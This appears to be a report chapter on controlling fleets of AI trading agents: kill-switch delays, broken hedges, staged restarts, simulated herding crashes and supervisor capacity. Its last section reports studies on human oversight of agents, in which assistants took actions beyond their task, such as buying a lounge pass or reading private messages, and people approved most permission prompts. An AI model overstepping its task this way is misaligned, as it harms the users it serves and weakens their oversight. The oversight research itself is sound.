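loss = loss per second × seconds until the stop takes effect

Suppose a fault makes agent 9 buy $10,000 of bitcoin and sell it back once a second. At a fee of 0.1 per cent a trade, each round trip costs $20 in fees, plus about $5 for the gap between the buying and selling prices, so the agent loses about $25 a second.

| Delay | Seconds | Loss |
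|---|---|---|
| Nobody has noticed | 300 | $7,500 |
| Staff discuss what to do | 60 | $1,500 |
| The stop takes effect | 4 | $100 |
| Total | 364 | $9,100 |

A kill switch that worked in one second instead of four would save $75, while an alarm that alerted staff after one minute instead of five would save $6,000. The time people take to notice a problem and decide what to do matters far more than the speed of the switch. This was also true at Knight Capital, a US trading firm that took about 45 minutes to stop a faulty program in 2012.

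Limits can shorten the delay or reduce the loss per second. A daily loss limit of $2,000 would have halted agent 9 after 80 seconds, even if no one had noticed the fault. A cap of 20 orders a minute would have allowed only ten round trips a minute and reduced the loss over the same 364 seconds to about $1,500.

Blocking the agent stops this kind of loss, but the operator still holds a net $70,000 of bitcoin, which loses $700 for every 1 per cent fall in the price.

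### Three venues confirm and one does not

Suppose the stock broker, the futures exchange and crypto exchange A all return empty lists, but exchange B does not answer. Agents 9 and 10 hold $80,000 of bitcoin there, and agent 9 has $30,000 of open orders to buy more. Bitcoin is falling by 0.02 per cent a second, or 1.2 per cent a minute. The operator doesn't know whether the orders have filled, so staff have to work with two cases:

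| | Orders at B did not fill | Orders at B filled |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin held by agents 7 to 10 | $160,000 | $190,000 |
| Bitcoin futures sold by agent 6 | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Net stake in bitcoin | $70,000 | $100,000 |
| Loss per second | $14 | $20 |
| Loss if the fall lasts ten minutes | $8,400 | $12,000 |

The gateway should record the higher figure until exchange B responds. Meanwhile, the operator can reduce the risk by selling $70,000 of the $80,000 of bitcoin that agents 7 and 8 hold on exchange A. The net stake then falls to zero if the orders did not fill and to $30,000 if they did. This works only if staff can still trade on exchange A, which is another reason to block the agents at the gateway rather than at the exchange.

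A timed cancel would also help here. If the operator had set a 60-second countdown at exchange B, the exchange would cancel the $30,000 of orders itself, provided its system was working. If Kraken's trading system is down when the countdown expires, Kraken cancels the orders as soon as the system returns.

Staff may also decide to wait, because a loss of $12,000 is only 1.2 per cent of this operator's $1,000,000 and a hurried sale has its own costs. An operator with the same capital but a position ten times as large would have to act in the first minute.

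### Stopping one half of a hedge

A stop can create risk if it interrupts a pair of trades halfway. Suppose agent 9 has just bought $30,000 of bitcoin, and agent 6 is about to sell futures for the same amount. If the gateway blocks all orders at that moment, the purchase stays unhedged. Unlike the futures exchange, the gateway can recognise the pair, but only if each order has a label linking it to the other. Staff can then complete the hedge or sell the bitcoin during the stop.

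Automatic cancels carry the same risk. FIA wants cancel on disconnect to be optional because it can increase a trader's risk, for instance when the cancelled order was a hedge. A timed cancel that removes all orders would presumably also remove a stop-loss order the operator had left at the exchange.

When staff decide to flatten, they should start with the unhedged part. In the bitcoin group, that means selling $70,000 of bitcoin on the crypto exchanges. The remaining $90,000 of bitcoin is hedged by $90,000 of futures, so the combined position gains or loses little when the price moves, and staff can close it later in small matching steps. If they closed both sides in steps of $10,000, the unhedged amount would never exceed $10,000. They still need to watch the margin on the futures.

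### The forced closures of 10 October 2025

Exchanges can also break up a hedge, as they did on a large scale on 10 October 2025. The United States had announced a 100 per cent tariff on Chinese imports, and prices fell in most markets. *Market Update* (2025), by the crypto trading firm Wintermute, reports that exchanges closed $19 billion of leveraged positions within hours. Bitcoin fell 11 per cent, but the median fall among the 50 largest tokens was 54 per cent.

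As losses exceeded deposits, several exchanges forcibly closed profitable positions through auto-deleveraging. On Hyperliquid, the closures took place between 21:16 and 21:27 UTC, according to exchange data. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (Chitra, Thogiti and colleagues, 2026) counts roughly 16 rounds of these closures, although exchanges had designed the measure for a single use. A trader whose hedge survived one round could therefore lose it in the next.

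Some traders had bought some tokens and sold others short. According to Wintermute, Hyperliquid closed their short positions because these were profitable in the crash, which left the traders with only the positions that were losing money. As prices kept falling, they risked having those closed too. More than 1,000 accounts on Hyperliquid had positions closed in this way, and Wintermute thinks this may have added to the cascade.

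Suppose a trader held $100,000 of a token at one exchange and had sold $100,000 of it short at another. When the token had fallen 30 per cent, the trader had lost $30,000 on the holding and gained $30,000 on the short position. The second exchange then closed the short position. The token kept falling, to 54 per cent below its starting price, and the trader lost another $24,000 on what was meant to be a position with no exposure to the price.

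According to Wintermute, prices rebounded by 84 per cent on average within 30 minutes of the low. A token that fell from 100 to 46 and then rose by 84 per cent would have returned to about 85. If the trader's exchange closed the remaining half near the low, the trader was left with the $24,000 loss and missed the recovery.

Flattening during those minutes was also expensive. Wintermute found that the volume of orders near the market price on centralised exchanges fell by about 65 per cent, then recovered to more than 90 per cent of its earlier level within 35 minutes. *Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* (2026) measured how many traders were supplying those orders, giving less weight to minor ones. The average token had the equivalent of 8.7 equal suppliers at 18:00 UTC, 2.8 at 21:00 and 6.9 by midnight. An operator who halted and waited an hour would have got a better price than one who sold at 21:20,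 when there were very few buyers, but as in August 2007, nobody could be sure of that at the time.

It is unclear how many of the forced closures broke a hedge. Hyperliquid's public data would not show the other half of a hedge if it was held at another exchange, and Wintermute gives no count. BitMEX (2026), an exchange with an interest in criticising its rivals, says the closures disrupted hedged strategies across several exchanges and that professional traders then withdrew, leaving the thinnest order books since 2022. According to The Defiant, a crypto news site, BitMEX's report found that losses fell more heavily on these professionals than on retail traders. The accounts agree on the mechanism, though all the firms behind them do business in these markets.

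Some of the closures may have been unnecessary. Chitra calculated that Hyperliquid took between $45.0 million and $51.7 million more in profits than it needed to cover the shortfall, equivalent to about $650 million in excess closures. Critics have questioned the estimate's benchmark, partly because it uses prices that nobody knew at the time.

An operator's gateway has to recognise forced closures. The fill arrives without a gateway label, just like a trade made with a stolen key, but halting everything and replacing the key would leave the other half of the hedge exposed. If the venue marks the fill as a forced closure, the gateway should immediately recalculate the net position, block purchases by the agents trading the remaining half, and prompt staff to decide whether to sell that half or open a new hedge elsewhere.

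### Who may stop what

Staff need to be able to stop less than the whole fleet, because each wider stop interrupts more hedges. One reasonable division of authority is this:

| What to stop | When | Main danger | Who may order it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | It breaks a limit or sends strange orders | Another agent may depend on its hedge | The gateway automatically, or anyone on duty |
| One strategy | A rule, model or news feed that several agents share is suspect | The operator may miss an agent that uses the same source | Anyone on duty |
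| One venue | The venue's replies or records are wrong | Hedges that span two venues lose one side | The risk officer on duty, or the gateway if the venue goes silent |
| Everything | The gateway's records are unreliable, or the fleet reaches its shared loss limit | Nobody adjusts any position | Anyone on duty, or the gateway automatically |

If the supplier of a language model replaced it with a faulty version, staff would want to stop agents 3, 4, 8 and 10, which use it, and leave the others running. They could do this quickly only if the control centre already grouped agents by model, news feed and strategy as well as by venue.

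Anyone on duty should be able to halt every agent without asking permission. A mistaken ten-minute halt usually means missing some trades, but the delay while someone looks for the right manager could cost more. The risk officer should decide whether to flatten, or close all open positions, unless the operator has already set an automatic rule for it. Flattening locks in losses, and trading in a hurry gets worse prices.

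The exchanges' own kill switch levels may not fit this division. CME Group's *Enforcing Kill Switch* describes three: one connection, a whole trading firm, and everything guaranteed by a clearing firm, which answers to the exchange for its customers' trades. If agents 5 and 6 shared a connection, staff could not use the switch on agent 5 alone, so each agent needs its own connection. To stop three connections but not the whole firm, staff have to send three separate instructions.

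Nobody can lift a kill imposed at a different level. If the clearing firm and the operator both stop agent 5, both must lift their kills before it can trade again. This prevents a trader from overriding the firm that carries the risk, as FIA recommends. But an administrator at a trading firm can lift a kill that another administrator there imposed.

### Reconciling before a restart

Before any agent trades again, staff should establish what the operator owns and which orders are live. They can do this from the venue's records of orders and fills, as they do for daily reconciliation. CME's FirmSoft covers fills for the current day and up to seven past days, which is usually enough to trace a position back to before the fault.

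Orders that seemed to have gone can return. *Order attributes*, from the European futures exchange Eurex, explains that after a system failure the exchange reloads one type of order from its database and restores its place in the queue. CME Group's *Order Entry Path DR Process* says that good-till-cancel and good-till-date orders survive a switch to the backup site, while other orders disappear. Staff should therefore ask for the list of open orders again when the market reopens after an outage at the venue.

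The agents' records will also be out of date. Agent 3's memory may include orders that the gateway refused during the halt, or a plan that made sense at yesterday's prices. Staff should replace each agent's position with the venue's figure and discard any decision the agent made before or during the stop.

### Finding the cause

A rule-based agent is easier to investigate. Staff can feed the recorded prices to a copy of agent 7 and check whether it produces the same bad orders. If it does, they can change the rule and test the copy on the same prices again.

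One normal run of a language-model agent proves little. Staff should replay the saved instructions, news and memory many times, without a connection to any venue, and count how often the bad order appears. If each run independently had a 5 per cent chance of producing the mistake, 20 replays would miss it about one time in three, and 60 about one time in 20. The replays should use the same version of the model, which may no longer be available if the supplier has replaced it.

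If staff don't find the cause but are confident that the fault lay in one agent and that the limits outside it worked, they can still restart the others. If a limit failed, every agent should stay stopped, because they all depend on the same gateway.

### Restoring the agents in stages

A staged restart limits what a remaining fault can do. For agents with a normal exposure cap of $80,000, the stages might be:

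| Stage | Agents that trade | New exposure allowed for each | Shortest duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rehearsal | None. The gateway records the orders that all ten would have sent | $0 | One hour |
| Rule-based agents | Agent 6 first, then 1, 2, 5, 7 and 9 | $8,000 | One day |
| All agents | Agents 3, 4, 8 and 10 as well | $8,000 | One day |
| Half size | All ten | $40,000 | Three days |

Agent 6 comes first because its futures protect the bitcoin that four other agents hold. Even if all ten agents repeated the fault at once, the $8,000 limit on each would cap the added exposure at $80,000.

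The smaller limit has to apply only to new exposure. Agent 10 already holds $60,000 of bitcoin, and an $8,000 cap on its total position might make the gateway or the agent treat that holding as a breach and sell most of it. The gateway should refuse purchases beyond the allowance but always accept orders that reduce the fleet's risk. Before the first agent trades, staff also need to restart every timed cancel and test it with a small order.

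A second person should approve each stage, because the engineer who repaired the fault has a motive to believe the repair worked. The approver should check the venues' positions, the replay results and the new limits, not just the engineer's summary. Rules that one US exchange filed with the SEC include a similar safeguard. After a breached limit triggers a block, the exchange restores a firm's access only with that firm's consent and, if the firm has chosen this, its clearing firm's consent as well.

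Most venues don't require a second person on the operator's staff to approve a restart. CME lets one administrator undo another's kill, and Cboe's block can lapse overnight without anyone's consent. The operator should therefore keep its own block at the gateway until two people have approved the restart under separate logins that no agent can use. A retail customer who runs several agents alone has no colleague to ask, but can wait until the next day to restart. This is a weaker check, though it prevents a decision in the same hour as the loss.

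## Automatic halts when many agents react alike

In the example of agent 9, staff needed five minutes to notice a fault and one more to decide what to do. When many agents react to the same news, prices can crash and start to recover in about six minutes. Only an automatic control can act soon enough, and the operator has to decide in advance whether it should halt the agents or sell their positions. Wang and Saxena compared the two in a simulated market whose agents traded like three current language models.

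### How three models traded one position

Wang and Saxena first measured how GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash responded to 108 market situations, giving each model every situation three times. In each situation, the model held 300 shares and had to choose whether to buy, sell or hold. The situations combined three stocks, nine price changes over the previous five minutes (from −6 to +6 per cent), and a position that was either new or 3 per cent down. Half also included an unsourced report that the company was under investigation over its accounts.

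After this report, DeepSeek and Gemini sold in every case and Luna in 77 per cent, and they nearly always sold the whole position. They differed more in how they reacted to price alone. Luna never traded without a headline. DeepSeek sold in 89 per cent of cases when the price had fallen 6 per cent and the position was already losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall if its position was new, but sold in up to a third of cases if the position was losing. Luna agents can therefore start a crash on false news but won't deepen a fall that began elsewhere.

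Wang and Saxena also replayed four hoaxes that had moved real markets. All three models sold everything in response to a fake press release from 2000 about the technology company Emulex. When shown the false tweet sent from the Associated Press's hacked account in 2013, Gemini sold in only 28 per cent of cases, and most of its other replies named the hack or called the item a hoax. When the researchers changed "Barack Obama" to "the President", Gemini sold in 96 per cent of cases, so testing an agent on a famous hoax may show only whether it remembers that hoax.

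### The simulated market and its three shocks

The simulated market trades one stock for one hour. The stock is worth $100 throughout, so any lower price is an error that trading should correct. Each agent manages 300 shares for a different investor and makes a trading decision every 240 seconds, the delay that Wang and Saxena measured for TradingAgents. The agents start their cycles at different times, and they buy or sell with the probabilities measured from one of the models.

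Value traders buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100. If someone sells a steady 200 shares a second, the price settles at about $97.50, where value traders buy all 200. Each share sold lowers the price by $0.0004 at first, and this effect grows up to fivefold as the market becomes more volatile.

Ten minutes into the hour, one of three shocks begins:

| Shock | What happens | Fall in price without any agents |
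|---|---|---|
| Fake headline | The report of an investigation reaches about 14 in 15 agents | 0.1% |
| Sell programme | A trader sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes | 2.6% |
| Outside crash | A trader sells 220,000 shares over five minutes | 9.2% |

The outside crash imitates the Flash Crash of May 2010, when US share prices fell about 9 per cent and recovered within the hour. Wang and Saxena ran each setting 50 times, with up to 800 agents. They reused the same random price movements across settings so that differences came from the agents rather than chance. They counted any fall of at least 5 per cent as a flash crash.

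### Crashes without controls

The fake headline caused a flash crash in 2 per cent of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 30 per cent with 150 and 92 per cent with 200. With 300 or more agents, every run had a flash crash, whichever model the agents followed.

Four hundred agents own 120,000 shares, the same number that the sell programme sells, but the price fell 9.6 per cent when the agents reacted to the headline and 2.6 per cent under the programme. The agents sold within four minutes, while the programme took ten. If their sales had been spread evenly over those four minutes, they would have pushed the price down by about $6. Much of the remaining fall probably occurred because the agents sold in blocks of 300 shares, which arrived in clumps in a market that was already thinning. When each agent split its sale into four smaller orders, 200 agents no longer crashed the market in any run.

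Without any false news, 300 DeepSeek agents also turned the sell programme into a flash crash in 94 per cent of runs. The outside crash deepened from 9.2 per cent to 13.8 per cent with 200 DeepSeek agents, 17.3 per cent with 400 and 23.7 per cent with 800. With 800 Gemini agents it deepened only to 11.6 per cent, because they did some buying as the price fell. Luna agents had no effect on either shock.

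The result for the headline is the firmest. In a separate check, Luna made each agent's decisions live in the ten minutes after the headline, and the market crashed about as often as before. The price-driven results are less firm because they rely on only nine answers for each market state. When Wang and Saxena resampled those answers, the share of runs in which 800 Gemini agents turned the sell programme into a crash ranged from none to all.

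### An order freeze and a loss halt

Two automatic controls stopped most of this, and neither involved a language model.

The order freeze blocks new orders from all agents for ten minutes. It starts when the price falls within 60 seconds by more than three times the standard deviation of one-minute price moves in a calm market. In the simulation, that is a fall of only about 15 cents on a $100 share.

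The loss halt stops an agent from trading once it has lost more than 3 per cent of a full position, or about $900 on 300 shares bought at $100, but the agent keeps its shares. Wang and Saxena combined this halt with a cap of 300 shares on each position. They calculated losses from the broker's prices, not from any text that reached the model.

They also tested a rule that lets an agent act on a headline only if a second source confirms it. The table gives the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

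| Controls | Fake headline | Sell programme | Outside crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Order freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Loss halt and position cap | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Order freeze, loss halt and cap | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Second source only | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| All of these controls | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

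The freeze worked when the agents reacted to the headline because their decisions were spread over four minutes, so the first few sales triggered it before most agents had sold. The loss halt acted later because the agents sold on the headline before any of them had lost money. With the loss halt alone, 6 per cent of runs still crashed.

Checking for a second source prevented the headline crash completely but did not help when agents reacted to prices. The check also depends on the sources being independent. When another outlet copied the false report and half of the 400 agents accepted it, the market crashed in 88 per cent of runs. Adding the freeze and the loss halt prevented the crash in every run.

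### Why halting worked and selling did not

When Wang and Saxena replaced the loss halt with a stop-loss that sold the position at the same 3 per cent loss, 400 of 450 shocks ended with the price down by more than half. Many traders would expect a 3 per cent loss limit to sell the position in this way.

Suppose an agent bought at $100 and its stop-loss sells at $97. Its 300 shares lower the price by at least 12 cents, and by up to 60 cents once the market has thinned. This drop pushes other agents past their thresholds, and their sales do the same to more agents. If all 400 agents sold at once, their 120,000 shares would lower the price by $48 even with no thinning. Value traders could not buy them fast enough, because even at $80 they buy only 1,600 shares a second.

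The stop-loss did more damage than the models' selling because it reacted to each new price immediately, while the models spread their sales over four minutes. The order freeze didn't help because the stop-loss orders bypassed it. The outside crash ended in a collapse in all 150 runs. Xia and colleagues also list simultaneous stop-losses among the plausible dangers of agents with similar reasoning.

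A halted agent still loses money if the market falls. In the outside crash, its $30,000 of shares falls to about $27,240 before recovering. That loss of about $2,760 is more than three times the $900 loss that triggered the halt. Holding works here partly because the stock's underlying value stays at $100, so the researchers also tested a case in which true news lowered that value by 8 per cent for good. Without controls, 400 agents pushed the price another 9.6 to 11.1 per cent below the new value, and their investors ended 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points behind those who had held. With the freeze and the loss halt, the price ended within 0.1 per cent of the new value. But the value fell only once in this test. If a company's shares kept losing value for weeks, a halted agent would take the whole loss, so someone has to review each halt.

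The halt also needs a command to cancel open orders. In *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms* (2026), a study of a fleet of language-model managers, 133 good-till-cancelled orders were still open in 46 accounts after a pause on 11 October.

### False halts

The freeze sometimes stops agents when nothing is wrong. One 300-share sale moves the simulated price by 12 cents, close to the 15 cents that trigger the freeze, so ordinary trading can set it off. Wang and Saxena counted the freezes in hours without any shock:

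| Trigger | Freezes per calm hour, 400 DeepSeek agents | Freezes per calm hour, 400 Gemini agents |
|---|---|---|
| Fall of three standard deviations | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Fall of five standard deviations | 0.2 | 1.5 |

Since each freeze lasts ten minutes, the Gemini agents could spend 24 minutes of a calm hour unable to trade, or 15 minutes with the looser trigger. With both controls at the tighter setting, they traded 4.1 per cent of their holdings an hour instead of 9.8 per cent. Part of that drop came from the position cap, which stopped agents with 300 shares from buying more. With a cap of 600 shares, they again traded 9.8 per cent an hour.

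The looser trigger gave less protection, and the deepest fall was up to 1.5 percentage points greater than in a market without agents. This is a good trade-off for most operators, because staff tend to switch off a control that interrupts trading twice an hour.

An operator can estimate the number of false halts before installing such a freeze. If one-minute price changes followed a bell curve, a stock would fall by three standard deviations about once in 740 minutes, or roughly every second trading day. Bitcoin, which trades around the clock, would do so about twice a day. Real prices make extreme moves more often than that, so a fleet trading 20 stocks would freeze at least ten times a day unless each freeze covered only the stock that had fallen. Replaying last year's prices would give a better estimate.

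### Faster models and the exchange's own pause

In the simulation, using a faster model for agents that needed four minutes to decide made the outside crash worse. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the fall grew from 17.3 per cent at the original speed to 24.6 per cent when they decided every 120 seconds and 35.9 per cent when they decided every 60 seconds. The faster agents sold into the fall sooner, before value traders had absorbed the earlier sales. With the freeze and the loss halt, the fall stayed at 9.2 per cent even for the fastest agents. An operator who wants a quicker response to a crash should therefore speed up the halt rather than the model.

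Exchanges also have their own automatic pause. Under the US Limit Up-Limit Down rule, as Wang and Saxena modelled it, the price cannot move more than 5 per cent from its average over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. After the fake headline, this pause did not start in any of 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents.

The exchange's pause can miss a large fall because its boundary is set 5 per cent below the five-minute average price, which drops as the price does. If the price falls steadily from $100 to $92 in four minutes, the average is then $96.80 and the boundary is $91.96, so an 8 per cent fall triggers no pause. In the simulation, 400 DeepSeek agents pushed the price down by 8.2 per cent with this rule in force. The outside crash was sharper and triggered two pauses in a typical run, but the agents still deepened it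 to 12.9 per cent. The operator's freeze compares the price with its level a minute earlier and reacts to a much smaller fall, so it starts long before the exchange's pause would.

### Other simulations of herding

Agents that act alike can sometimes stabilise a market. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), Ross and colleagues simulated a market in which language-model traders gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random. For all three families of models, the price stayed closer to the asset's true value as the share of language-model traders rose, because they detected mispricing and traded against it together. Acting alike did harm when they shared misleading commentary.

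Language models may also act less alike when the right choice depends on what others will do. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, simulated investors who could withdraw early from a fund, where each withdrawal made staying less attractive for the rest. The language models all withdrew when the fund was weak and all stayed when it was strong. In between, they formed different beliefs about one another, and only some withdrew. Simpler programs that learned by trial and error acted together more consistently. When the fund could default, they withdrew too often, because a few bad outcomes strongly affected what they learned. An operator therefore can't assume that its older, non-language agents won't herd.

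Language models act alike when a headline points clearly in one direction, but they may differ when the situation is ambiguous. *Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets* (2026) varied how many simulated traders imitated others and how strongly they did so. Liquidity came under stress when both were high. A shared false headline can produce both conditions within minutes.

It is much less certain how many agents it takes to cause a crash. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) could not estimate this, because it tested false news on trading agents in a backtest, which leaves out the effect of their orders on the price. Wang and Saxena's figure depends on the depth of the market. In a market five times deeper, 1,000 agents caused a crash in at most 24 per cent of runs, and 1,500 did so in every run. That is about 1 per cent of Robinhood's agent accounts in September 2026, but all of them would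 have to trade the same stock on the same model's decisions. Xia and colleagues recommend treating such simulations as a source of hypotheses, which seems right for the agent counts. The advantage of halting over selling is better supported, since it follows from a simple mechanism.

The Bundesbank, the Bank of England and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) have begun a simulation called *Project Logos* (2026). They will compare fund managers that follow rules with ones that use language models, and look for conditions that strengthen or weaken correlated decisions. BIS also plans to test behaviour under stress and possible interventions, and to publish a proof-of-concept report. The project was still under way in June 2026. It concerns how managers divide a portfolio, so its results may be more relevant to slow herding than to a crash that lasts four minutes.

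### What carries over to one operator

The simulated agents belong to separate investors and together hold $12 million of one thinly traded stock. The operator with ten agents and $1,000,000 has far less effect on prices, especially in bitcoin or the shares of large companies. Its agents are unlikely to start a crash, but they could be caught in one along with thousands of agents that belong to strangers.

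In a thin market, a richer operator could cause a sharp price fall alone. Suppose ten agents each held 3,000 shares of the simulated stock, worth $3 million in total. If all their stop-losses fired together, selling the 30,000 shares would lower the price by at least $12. If the operator instead sold them evenly over an hour, at about eight shares a second, the price would settle only about 10 cents lower. A control centre can arrange this by putting all ten agents' sales into one queue, which separate investors cannot do.

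The operator can also make its agents less likely to act together. Wang and Saxena tested several changes to the DeepSeek agents after the fake headline:

| Change | Runs that crash with 200 agents | Runs that crash with 400 agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 100% |
| Three models mixed | 92% | 100% |
| Five investor personalities | 4% | 100% |
| Each sale split into four orders | 0% | 100% |
| Each agent on its own cycle of 60 to 600 seconds | 0% | 13% |

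Varying the timing helped most and has few drawbacks. Mixing models hardly helped, because all three usually sold on this headline. Mixing personalities had a side effect, because one of the five was a momentum trader, who sells when prices fall. With that mixture, 400 Luna agents turned the sell programme into a crash in every run, although ordinary Luna agents had ignored it. These changes raise the number of agents needed to cause a crash, but the halts worked for every variation, and an operator cannot influence the timing of other people's agents.

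The comparison is between a market where everyone halts and one where everyone sells, which limits its use to a small operator, who might get a good price by selling early while others hold. But an agent that decides every four minutes is rarely early. In the headline runs with 400 DeepSeek agents, investors' agents sold 63 per cent of their shares at least 5 per cent below value.

### When flattening may still be right

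The simulated investors own their shares outright, so nobody can force them to sell. If an agent uses leverage, a halt may only postpone its sale until the price is worse. Agent 5 holds $100,000 of stock-index futures. If it had deposited only its $10,000 margin, a 9.2 per cent fall would leave $800, and the exchange would probably close the position near the bottom. A 17.3 per cent fall would leave the agent owing $7,300. If it had its full $100,000 on deposit, the same halt would be safe.

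The operator can check in advance whether a halt is reasonable for each account. It is reasonable if the cash in the account would cover the worst fall the operator has planned for and still meet the exchange's minimum margin. If it wouldn't, the operator should reduce the position while the market is calm. Once a crash has begun, selling part of the position early may still be better than waiting for the exchange to sell all of it.

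A broken hedge is another reason to trade during a halt, especially with options. Robinhood opened options trading by agents to all its US customers in July 2026, according to Wang and Saxena. A put option gives its buyer the right to sell a share at a fixed price, and the option's seller must buy the share if the buyer uses that right. Suppose an agent sells a put with a fixed price of $100 and buys another at $95 for protection, collecting a net $1 a share on a contract for 100 shares. It can lose at most $400, because the second option covers any fall below $95. If a halt came between the sale and the purchase, and the premium were still $1 a share, the operator could lose up to $9,900. Staff should then buy the missing option or buy back the one the agent sold.

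In both cases the loss halt can stay automatic at 3 per cent. An automatic sale should have a different trigger, such as the spare margin in a leveraged account, and should close one position at a time in small orders with a minimum price. For everything else, a person can decide after the halt, when the price is no longer changing by the second.

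## How many agents one person can supervise

After an automatic halt, someone still has to find out what happened and decide what to do, while monitoring the agents that are still trading. The number of agents one person can supervise depends on how long each can run unattended and how much time each intervention takes.

### The fan-out estimate

Robotics researchers use an estimate called fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from a robot's neglect time, which is how long it can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. They compare this with the interaction time, which is how long a person then needs to put it right:

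fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose a trading agent can run alone for 20 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention. The fan-out, or number of agents one person can supervise, is 20 ÷ 2 + 1 = 11. The person spends 2 minutes on the first agent, then 20 minutes on the other ten, and returns to the first just as it needs help again. Researchers still use the formula. *FleetScape* (2026), for example, used a version of it to choose how many drones each pilot in a study should supervise.

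For a trading agent, neglect time depends mostly on how much money it can lose before anyone looks. At $25 a second, Agent 9's fault would have lost $2,000 in 80 seconds. If the gateway halts the agent after a $2,000 loss, staff can leave it for hours, though a sudden jump in prices remains a risk. Someone working alone with crypto agents needs limits that make every agent safe to leave overnight.

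Fan-out is an upper limit. Olsen and Goodrich point out that interaction time grows with the number of robots, because the person has to remember what each one was doing. A person with 11 agents would also be busy every minute of the day. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Staying below that level would reduce the 11 agents to seven. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes an experiment by Olsen and Wood in which the benefit of adding simulated robots levelled off at about eight.

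### When ten agents need help at once

The formula assumes that agents need help one after another. If ten agents each need 2 minutes of help at the same moment, the last waits 18 minutes and the average wait is 9 minutes. If each agent loses $100 a minute while it waits, the total loss is $9,000.

A supervisor's average workload doesn't show how many agents may need help at once. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimated that ten robots would keep one person busy between 8.5 and 30.8 per cent of the time, depending on the task, but warned that these averages don't limit how many alerts can arrive at once or how long the waiting times can be. Trading agents are especially likely to need help at the same time, because a single headline or exchange failure can affect them all.

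Cummings and Mitchell therefore added waiting time to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With an average wait of 3 minutes, the estimate for the trading agents falls from 11 to 20 ÷ 5 + 1 = 5.

To measure realistic waits, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated military drones in two half-hour sessions. The participants had different levels of software support. Waiting reduced the estimated number of drones a person could handle by 36 to 67 per cent. The same reductions would cut 11 trading agents to between four and seven.

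Most of the waiting happened because nobody had noticed the problem. The average wait was 264 seconds for unnoticed problems and 35 seconds for problems in a queue. The simulation ran several times faster than a real mission, and each level of support had only three participants, so the proportions matter more than the exact times.

More automation helped but did not solve the problem. At the highest level of automation, the software armed and fired the drones' weapons itself unless the participant objected within 30 seconds, and estimated capacity still fell by 36 per cent. Another version suggested ways to spread out busy periods, but its users spent so much time perfecting the schedule that they overlooked drones that needed attention. Staff in a trading control centre could similarly be adjusting one agent's limits and fail to notice that another had stopped responding.

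The design of the controls also affects how long requests wait for an operator. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) compared three ways for remote operators to help automated vehicles past road works. Waits grew with the number of requests, but they were shortest when operators planned a path for the vehicle and longest when they guided its trajectory. In trading, the equivalent of the quickest method is to halt all ten agents with one command and then investigate them one at a time.

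### 720 false alarms for each real one

An alarm should help staff notice a problem sooner, but only if they take it seriously. If a control centre checks each of 50 agents ten times a minute, and one check in 10,000 raises a false alarm, staff will get a false alarm every 20 minutes on average.

- 50 agents × 10 checks × 60 minutes = 30,000 checks an hour
- 30,000 ÷ 10,000 = 3 false alarms an hour, or 72 a day
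- With one real incident every ten days, 720 false alarms for each real one

A member of staff who dismissed every alarm would be right 99.9 per cent of the time. Checking the 24 false alarms in an eight-hour shift takes only 48 minutes, at 2 minutes each, but staff learn from it that alarms mean nothing. Running fewer agents doesn't make an alarm more likely to be real, because real incidents fall in the same proportion as false alarms.

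The control centre could wait for two failed checks in a row before raising an alarm. If false alarms were independent, this would cut them from 72 a day to about one every 139 days. The extra check would take six seconds and cost about $150 for agent 9. But false alarms often have a lasting cause, such as a stopped price feed, that would make the second check fail too.

### People who approve without reading

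Most recent evidence on how people respond to repeated warnings comes from AI agents that write software or run errands. Like some trading agents, these agents ask for permission before they act.

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Most of the prompts probably deserve approval, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic also tested whether people would block dangerous commands. According to a blog summary by the software company Hyrax, participants blocked 143 of 1,053 (13.6 per cent). They blocked about 17 per cent early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. An AI reviewer blocked 89 per cent, and its rate did not fall. Anthropic sells the AI reviewer, so the comparison needs independent confirmation.

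A fleet of ten agents that each place five orders a day would reach fifty prompts by the end of the first day.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The participants worked with one of three arrangements:

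| Arrangement | Prompts per person | Actions beyond the task that were blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The person approves every action | 18.0 | 60% |
| A model passes some actions and asks the person about the rest | 10.0 | 54% |
| The person sets rules in advance: allow, ask or never | 10.9 | 40% |

In the second arrangement, the model flagged all seven excessive actions, but people approved 46 per cent of them. In the third, participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions until the action came up. They then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control, so an operator can't rely on staff's own sense of control.

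The study is a single-author preprint, and Yan did not assign everyone in the third group at random. The participants had no real money at stake, and some may have thought the extra actions useful.

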